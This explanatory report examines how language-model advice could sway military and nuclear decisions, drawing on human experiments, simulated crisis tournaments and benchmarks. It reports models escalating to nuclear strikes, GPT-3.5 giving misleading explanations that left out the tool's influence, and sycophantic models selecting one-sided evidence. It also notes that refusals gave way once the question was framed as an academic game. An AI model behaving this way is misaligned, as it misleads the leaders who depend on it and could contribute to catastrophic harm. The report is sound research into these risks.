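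Short experiments may underestimate the trust that builds up with use. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a targeting system perform well for months may check it less than a participant using it for the first time. The aircraft studies also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

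### Labels, data and arguments

As far as the published accounts of these seven studies show, none of them tested free-form argument by a language model.

| Study | What participants received | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* | "Friend" or "enemy" | Changes from the first answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | "Friend" or "enemy" | Changes from the first answer, and errors |
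| *Black Box Warfare* | Target recommendations, some with source data | Approvals compared with those for human analysts |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of AI systems | Stated trust |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | A suggestion on a moral dilemma | Written reactions to a robot and a human |
| Holbrook and colleagues | A robot's agreement or disagreement | Reversals of the first judgement |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Labels on a screen | Decisions to shoot, with and without labels |

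The moral dilemma was the most similar to advice in prose, because participants responded to a suggestion about what they ought to do. Even there, the evidence is what participants wrote about the adviser, which is a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

The Israeli result gives some reason to think that a language model's reasons would sway officers more than a label does. If three pieces of source data shrank the preference for human analysts, a model that can supply any number of supporting details might remove it. The extra details might also be less accurate, as they were in the political experiments.

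Researchers could test whether such details mislead officers or help them catch mistakes by giving three groups of military participants the same mix of sound and unsound recommendations. One group would see each recommendation only as a label, another would also see the underlying data, and the third would have a model argue for each recommendation. The researchers would then count how many unsound recommendations each group approves.

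## Machine advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

In an experiment by Tao Burga, people followed a machine's advice to launch a nuclear first strike. Burga wrote up the study around 2024 as an undergraduate at Brown University. It was his honours thesis, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, an AI policy institute where he became a fellow. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing a language model's influence on a nuclear decision. Participants whose AI tool had always been reliable launched more than three times as often as those without a tool. But the study was small, and it could not show whether people followed the tool because of its reasons or because they were short of time.

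### Five crises with North Korea

The 113 participants each read five invented scenarios of a crisis between the United States and North Korea. Every scenario came with 25 warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea had moved to secure channels before an attack.

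After reading about each crisis, participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and chose whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator if they read all of them and spent no time thinking.

One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Burga had scripted but that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data.

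Participants could learn how reliable the tool was from the first four crises, which appeared in random order. After each decision, they found out whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the tool's assessment roughly matched the outcome all four times. In the other group, it was wrong once, when it rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the tool put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Like Petrov in 1983, participants faced a machine's warning while other evidence suggested it was wrong.

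### How much the tool changed decisions

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Tool that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |
| Tool that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |

The numbers of people are inferred from the percentages. They are the only whole numbers that fit all three percentages and add up to 113.

The reliable tool raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A standard approximation gives the margin of error:

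Standard error = √(0.314 × 0.686 ÷ 35 + 0.088 × 0.912 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.092

95% interval = 22.6 ± 1.96 × 9.2 ≈ 5 to 41 points

The ratio is even less certain. The launch rate was about 3.6 times as high with the reliable tool as without one, but the data are compatible with any ratio from 1.1 to 12.

This approximation is rough when only three people in a group launched. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about a 3% chance of a gap at least this large if the tool had no effect. If one of the 11 people who launched had not done so, that chance would have been about 6%, above the conventional 5% threshold. The result is reasonable evidence that the tool increased launches, but weak evidence of the size of the increase.

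Burga concluded that seeing the tool fail had protected people from trusting it too much, which suggests a possible form of training. People who had seen it fail launched at almost the same rate as people without a tool. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 13 points either way, so the tool might still have had a sizeable effect on them. The failure they saw was also a false alarm, the same kind of error they faced in the fifth crisis. Seeing the tool miss a real attack might not have made them as sceptical of its next warning.

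Whether the 11 people who launched showed automation bias depends on how much trust in the tool was justified. All four of its earlier forecasts had been correct, which is some reason to take it seriously. However, its 67% assessment was based only on the same 25 indicators that participants could see. Four correct forecasts are also weak grounds for starting a nuclear war, and 24 of the 35 people with the reliable tool did not launch.

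### From a risk estimate to a launch

Participants tended to launch a strike once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61%. Burga found this threshold by comparing their estimates with their decisions across the crises, and the estimates alone correctly predicted 89% of the decisions. If 61% estimates are accurate, 39 of every 100 strikes launched at that level would hit a country that was not about to attack.

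The tool's estimate of 67% was just above the threshold, so anyone who fully adopted it would probably have launched. An estimate of 55% might have worried people just as much without leading many of them to launch. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on the estimate Burga chose.

People with the reliable tool raised their own estimates, which suggests that it changed their beliefs. But the tool also recommended a strike, so some may have launched because they now expected an attack, and others because of the recommendation. A participant who had already decided to follow it might also have given a high estimate to justify that decision. Separating these explanations would require a group that saw the 67% without the recommendation.

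The simulation also offered only two options, launching or not launching. Burga points out that leaders who believe a false warning might instead put their nuclear forces on alert. The other side could see this as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. A leader might order an alert at a much lower risk than 61%, so counting launches may miss the more likely way for bad advice to start a war.

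### What the experiment could not separate

No group received the same assessment from a human, and Burga acknowledges that a credible human analyst might have swayed people just as much. The result would then show trust in advisers generally, not automation bias. In the cadet study by Kahn and colleagues, which did include human analysts, the source of the advice made little difference. Wrong advice from a trusted model would be dangerous either way, but replacing the model with a person would not remove the danger.

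The experiment also could not measure the effect of a fluent argument, because everyone with a tool received a scripted assessment and nobody received a bare number for comparison. Unlike a real language model, the script could not answer questions or objections.

Most participants were unlike the people who would handle a real warning. Their average age was 27, and 68% reported no significant expertise in any relevant field. Only 7% (about eight people) claimed expertise in nuclear security, and 9% (about ten) had a military affiliation. They were spread over three groups, which left too few in each to tell whether experts behave differently.

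All participants had the same time limit, so the results do not show whether they would have followed the tool less with ten minutes to read the indicators. The limit was also shorter than any of the estimates of a president's decision time, but those estimates concern missiles already in flight, while Burga's participants had to decide whether to strike first because an attack seemed likely. The study used only one test crisis, so its particular wording could have affected the result.

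### Language models in the same experiment

Burga also gave the five crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each model completed the survey ten times under each of the three conditions. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched in any run without the tool, but with the reliable tool, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

GPT-3.5's explanations were often misleading. For five of its nine launches, it wrote that the warning data looked dangerous, without mentioning the tool's assessment. But it never launched on the same data without the tool, so the assessment almost certainly led it to launch.

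An officer who read one of those explanations would have thought the model had found signs of an attack in the indicators. If one AI system's output is fed into another, the second may repeat the first one's mistake and present it as an independent reading of the evidence. Burga therefore recommends running such systems in parallel, without access to each other's outputs, and training them on different data so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

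GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also followed the tool, even though they do not share human limits of attention and memory. This hints that saving the effort of reading 25 indicators is not the whole reason people followed it. The evidence is weak, because the models may have limits of their own and ten runs of one model are not like ten different people.

### Playing the president in virtual reality

Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, conveys the pressure on a president better than a written survey does. Players take the oath of office and soon learn of an incoming nuclear strike. They must choose a response before the missiles destroy the American ICBMs. The simulation stops when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, so players never see the consequences.

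Accounts of the results differ. Kütt said during the project that very few players had declined to respond. But Riles writes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds chose to launch, even when advisers warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. That means one-third did not launch, which is more than Kütt described. Kütt may have been talking about an earlier set of players, or some players may have chosen a response that Weiner did not count as a launch.

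Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the players' actions and of interviews held afterwards, due for release in December 2025. Other researchers should now have access to them, and may be able to tell which advisers players questioned and whether those who heard about a possible false alarm asked for more evidence before choosing.

The launch rate was far higher than the 9% among Burga's participants without a tool, but the scenarios differed too much to show that immersion or pressure makes people launch. Weiner and Kütt's players believed missiles were on their way and had a list of retaliatory options, while Burga's participants saw mostly calm indicators and would have had to start the war themselves.

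Weiner's account of the players' reasoning is more useful here than the launch rate. She told the Guardian that players wished they knew more but felt "pressure to make a decision anyway". In an interview with Riles, she said that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and put protecting military assets ahead of human survival. If so, an adviser who uses the familiar language of military planning may sound convincing regardless of the evidence. This applies to both human advisers and language models, though the published descriptions of the simulation do not mention an AI adviser.

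Weiner also told Scientific American that people under such pressure forget what they had told themselves to remember. A president might know that a model can be wrong, or intend to ask what the radar shows, and then forget during the call. Warnings given in advance may therefore protect leaders less than a reminder that appears with the advice.

The simulation cannot show how much of this was due to time pressure. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and its summary does not compare hurried players with unhurried ones.

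### Time pressure and reliance on AI

Time pressure is likely to increase reliance on AI when checking its advice takes much longer than reading it. Someone with four seconds for each of 25 indicators can read a one-line assessment but may not have time to read the evidence behind it. A 30-second limit has little effect on someone who can check an answer in ten seconds.

This may explain why the time limit made little difference in the Wharton experiment, whose puzzles take only a little arithmetic to check. A missile warning can require an officer to compare data from several sources before all of it has arrived. The Wharton result is therefore weak evidence that officers would resist bad advice when short of time.

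Neither the aircraft experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* nor the reports of hurried approvals in Gaza can isolate the effect of a deadline.

To test directly whether the tool increases launches more when people are in a hurry, researchers would need to compare people with and without it under both short and long time limits, making four groups. The study would have to be much larger than Burga's. If the tool added 23 percentage points to the launch rate under a short limit and half as much under a long one, the study would need roughly 330 people in each group, or about 1,300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two effects.

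### Would leaders defer more in a real crisis?

High stakes might make leaders more careful. If people follow a tool's advice mainly to save effort, they should think harder when millions of lives depend on the answer. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

The stakes might also make leaders' judgement worse. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) argues that mental shortcuts are a particular problem in crises, because uncertainty, missing information and serious consequences can all distort judgement. A frightened leader may want to think more carefully but be less able to do so. Burga likewise expects stress and time pressure to make it harder to think independently.

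Burga suggests that leaders may also differ from his participants by being more willing to think hard, more sceptical of AI, or more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Reluctance would raise a leader's threshold for launching, so leaders might launch much less often than the participants while trusting the tool just as much. For example, a president who would strike only at 95% certainty could still accept an estimate of 67% from the tool and put forces on alert.

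A real system would be harder to check than Burga's. His participants could see all 25 indicators, while a military system might analyse thousands at once. Its users would often have to either accept its summary or ignore it, and they might see nothing as obvious as a page of calm indicators to show that a summary was false.

Real users might also build trust in a tool over months or years, rather than over four crises as in the experiment. Nearly all of their experience with it would come from peacetime, and Messmer identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for nuclear uses of AI.

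Most of the people with long experience of the tool would be the officers and analysts who use it every day. A president who had rarely seen it might not particularly trust it, but might trust the officer who relays its estimate.

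## What language models recommend in military crises

Burga decided in advance that the tool in the experiment would recommend a strike, but a real language model might recommend something else. When researchers ask recent models for a single decision in a nuclear crisis, the models almost never choose to use nuclear weapons, though some threaten to use them about a fifth of the time. When models play the leaders in long simulated crises, nearly every game reaches nuclear strikes or threats against cities. Recommendations also vary with the instructions, the country and chance.

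### The first simulations

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated conflicts among eight invented nations. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise the results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They report that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer.

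Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. All of these models are now several generations old.

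### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The powers were loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

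On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
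| 0 | Forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, such as a test explosion |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strike, starting with one on a military target |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of nuclear attack on cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

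Each model played 12 games against the others and one against itself, which counts as two appearances, for a total of 14. The next table shows how often each model reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

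GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which had a value of 1000 in the simulation. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three steps higher, and this raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1000. Gemini chose 1000 once, in a scenario that described its opponent as preparing a massive nuclear strike.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest choice was a return to the starting positions, which the models made 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Nuclear pressure rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the actions at 125 or higher. In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though the simulation had reminded them of the consequences.

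The models' written reasoning could make extreme choices sound moderate. GPT-5.2 described a campaign of several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened its opponent's cities on the same turn. A leader who read such a recommendation might mistake the careful wording or the admission of doubt for caution.

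### What the 95% figure counts

Much of the coverage of the tournament repeated the figure of 95%, but not always for the same thing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling in the headline, then quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20 (95%). At least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games, and 850 or higher in 76%.

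The figure for tactical use may be too high, because a threat against cities scores 850 or 950 even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon. Payne seems to report three such threats made before any nuclear use. If each came in a different game and no strikes followed, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would have included an actual strike.

Counting games also makes nuclear use look more frequent than counting decisions does, since a game qualifies if either side reaches 450 once. The 329 turns produced 658 choices. Payne's table on deterrence lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that had a following turn. Final turns could add at most two per game, or 42:

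28 ÷ 658 ≈ 4%

(28 + 42) ÷ 658 ≈ 11%

The models therefore made somewhere between 4% and 11% of their choices at this level. That is still alarming, because a single nuclear strike could start a nuclear war.

### GPT-5.2 under deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory won if neither had already secured a decisive lead. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

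| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest level in each game | 175 | 900 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back even when losing, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it often escalated sharply near the end. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike. Claude, by contrast, did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games compared with all six without one.

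The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because no scenario was run both with and without one, and some of the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat would destroy the government and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

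The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, in which national survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 carried out nuclear strikes in both games it played in that scenario. Payne also writes that in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, which had no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back, though his list of the 21 games does not include those rounds.

If the effect is real, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have overestimated its safety. Launch on warning imposes a much stricter deadline than any in the tournament.

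### What such games can show

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, and Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames, object to treating these simulations as evidence about real crises. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they explain that wargames are used to study human judgement. The players bring professional knowledge, habits and attitudes to risk, and researchers learn as much from how they reach a decision as from the decision itself. When language models replace the human players, researchers are collecting data about the models instead.

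This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict how Washington and Moscow would behave, but it matters less for predicting what advice a model would give. A bigger weakness there is that the game's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made concessions would usually have lost ground. Threats against cities also had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

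Those rules make it less surprising that the models never made concessions. A model asked to help a president avoid a war might behave differently from one trying to win a contest for territory. But the rules cannot explain why three models behaved so differently from one another, or why GPT-5.2 lost four games that had no deadline rather than escalate as far as its opponents.

Panda and Reddie think the models may have learned to escalate from their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn mostly the public position.

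Payne's paper suggests that RLHF made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint. They also write that the paper blames RLHF for making models prone to escalate, which is nearly the opposite. The high escalation of GPT-4-Base, which had no RLHF, fits Payne's explanation better, although he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that explanation.

### A benchmark of single decisions

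Jensen and colleagues asked language models for one decision at a time to avoid the incentives of a game. Their team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The other 75 were about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

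The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts, which they put to eight models five times each:

9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

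Both the benchmark and Payne's tournament tested GPT-5.2, so a change of model cannot be the only reason their results differ. A long game gives a model many chances to escalate, and each side's moves can provoke the other. The benchmark had no opponent who responded and no territory to win. Its results are probably better evidence of the first recommendation a model would give than of its advice after days of a worsening crisis.

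The models' recommendations varied widely by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of the variation may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a planner who used a model to play North Korea in an exercise would see nuclear recommendations about three times as often as one who used it to advise the United States.

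Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues in which models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. That benchmark covered different models and included non-nuclear force, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

Some models also recommended more force when the prompt added pressure. The added text said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, as a real briefing easily could. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change.

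A model that is cautious on one question may not be on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same scenarios, so we cannot tell whether officers would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models did. They also did not define any answer as correct, and in some scenarios a threat might be defensible.

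The fixed list of answers also constrained the models. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all scenario types, most of the alternatives the models proposed, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A model writing freely might therefore give more qualified advice than the scores suggest.

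### Different answers to the same question

Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that models could change their decisions in a simulated military crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. When the benchmark later tested nuclear decisions, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%.

| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
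|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The last column matters most for nuclear command. On about a quarter of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who asked only once would see a confident, reasoned answer and no sign that another run might give a different one. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear recommendations came from prompts where its runs split this way.

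Some of the variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers left a good deal of randomness in the models' answers and shuffled the order of the options each time. Less randomness would probably make the advice more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons and can win by launching them. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied officers who ask the same model the same question in their own languages might therefore get different advice.

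Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch. All nine models took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse a planner who called the question an exercise.

### Changing the set-up

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reran a version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, starting from a neutral situation. They tried to reduce escalation by changing two things that ordinary users can control, the model's instructions and its temperature, which sets how randomly it picks each piece of text.

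In simplified form, the temperature T changes the probability p of each possible answer as follows:

New probability of an answer = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible answers

Suppose a model would recommend a blockade 60% of the time and talks 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the chance of a blockade becomes:

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 69%

At 0.01 it is practically 100%. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its likeliest answer, whether that answer is peaceful or not.

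Elbaum and Panter scored each nation's actions, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version of the simulation ten times and compared the average scores with those of the original set-up, which used a temperature of 1.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
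| An instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| An instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The original set-up produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each simulation, or about six across all eight nations and ten runs. There were none when the instruction to consider de-escalation was added. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They regard Mistral as a hard test because it had so little safety training, and they expect better results from more sophisticated models.

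That conclusion is too broad to rest on one small model in a neutral scenario. GPT-5.2 was far more advanced, yet it still became less restrained in the games with deadlines. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so their results don't show whether restraint made success less likely. The lower temperature presumably helped because Mistral's most likely choices were milder than its rarer ones. Lowering the temperature would increase escalation in a model whose most likely choices were the more aggressive ones.

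Their results do show that whoever writes the instructions can greatly change the recommendation. Each addition to the prompt was fewer than 50 words, and the original prompt was about 1,800. Someone could just as easily tell a model to emphasise resolve, and the benchmark's added sentences suggest that this might push some models towards nuclear threats. Two headquarters using the same model could receive different advice because their instructions differed, and an officer who saw only the advice would not know why.

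### When a model agrees with its user

A model that isn't biased towards escalation can still give bad advice if it is sycophantic. A leader who already expects an attack may ask for signs of one, and the model may supply them. Each sign might be real, but the leader becomes more confident without having seen a fair sample of the evidence.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are ten independent reports about an adversary, five alarming and five reassuring. An alarming report is 1.5 times as likely if the adversary is preparing an attack as if it is holding an exercise, and a reassuring report is 1.5 times as likely if it is an exercise. A leader who starts at 50% and reads all ten should stay at 50%, because the reports cancel out. If the model passes on only the five alarming ones, the odds of an attack become:

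1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or about 88%

A second leader who doubted the threat and received only the reassuring reports would end at about 12%. Both leaders would have read only accurate reports and reasoned correctly from them. Their mistake would be to assume that the model had chosen the reports without regard to their views.

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested this mechanism in their Princeton paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 members of the public to work out a number rule, a task with no military content.

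Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people in tasks like this guess that the numbers rise by two. The example 8, 10, 12 appears to confirm that guess, while 2, 8, 14 would show that it is wrong.

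| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, affected people in much the same way as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. That doubt makes a leader safer in a crisis when the evidence is unclear.

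A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot, so the examples were a bigger obstacle than flattery. A model can choose one-sided examples while sounding neutral.

The differences in confidence may be somewhat inaccurate because about 16% of those who saw random examples dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. The puzzle also had low stakes, and leaders may hold their views about an adversary more firmly than participants held a guess about numbers.

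Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons why ordinary models behave this way. People tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings can reward it. A model may also treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average.

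Tests of escalation can miss this problem because they usually do not tell the model what its user wants. The benchmark's scenarios on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons did include a local official's opinion, but every prompt in those scenarios had one, so the researchers could not measure its effect. A simple test would give a model the same crisis three times, once with a leader who favours a strike, once with a leader who opposes it and once with no opinion stated. If the recommendation changed to match the leader's view, a model that seemed restrained in the neutral version could still encourage a leader who wanted to attack.

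## How model-written advice could reach a nuclear decision

A language model's advice could reach someone involved in a nuclear decision in at least three ways. A leader or close adviser could ask a model directly. A model inside NC3 could summarise warnings or draft options. Or a model could write part of an intelligence assessment or war plan much earlier, and people could pass the text along until nobody knew that a model had written it. There is no public evidence that a language model has influenced a nuclear decision in any of these ways. But the US military already uses language models in conventional operations, and officers responsible for its nuclear forces want AI to help them prepare options.

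### AI in recent operations

The US military used Claude in its January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. Axios does not specify whether Claude summarised documents, drafted plans or did something else. Claude's use in the raid led to a standoff between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Elon Musk's xAI has also agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems.

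The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge in War on the Rocks (2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but the Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They cite Iran, where AI supported intelligence analysis and planning, as the most notable recent example.

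Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, says in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that campaign, or over 350 a day. AI helped US and Israeli forces to track their own units and possible targets, and to divide the targets among thousands of strikes. Neither Singer nor Scharre and Depp distinguish language models from other AI, such as software that recognises vehicles in images. Their accounts show that commanders will use AI to help plan a major campaign, but not that anyone acted on an argument AI had written.

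Singer's explanation for the Pentagon's priorities is that nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance, so nuclear forces have less need for software that finds moving targets quickly. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is some evidence of China's priorities, though a military would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects. Singer's explanation applies only to targeting. Deciding whether a warning is real, or what an adversary intends, is as hard in a nuclear crisis as in any other, and a military might well want help with it.

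The low priority of nuclear AI is reassuring about NC3, but much less reassuring about model-written advice that starts outside it. The Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning and intelligence analysis, which produce many of the documents a president's advisers would read in a crisis.

### A leader or adviser who asks a model

No public record shows a head of state asking a language model about using nuclear weapons. Singer considers it among "the most unlikely of political outcomes". Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He expects this to increase.

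Anyone with access to a model and a few spare minutes could consult it in this way, without a new military system or a change in procedure. A president would hardly have those minutes during a launch conference, but would have ample time in a crisis lasting days.

An adviser is the more likely user. Before a National Security Council meeting, an adviser might ask a model to list the options or find the flaws in a colleague's proposal, then present the results as their own thinking. The others at the meeting could not allow for the model's weaknesses because they would not know the adviser had used one.

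Speed could give a model extra influence at the start of a crisis. Singer writes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, but they had time to talk one another out of them and later dropped them. Singer is concerned about new weapons that leave leaders less time to reconsider, but the same tendency would favour a model, which can produce a full set of options before any specialist has written a page. A leader who consulted a model alone might have no colleagues to object, and the model might agree with whatever the leader already wanted.

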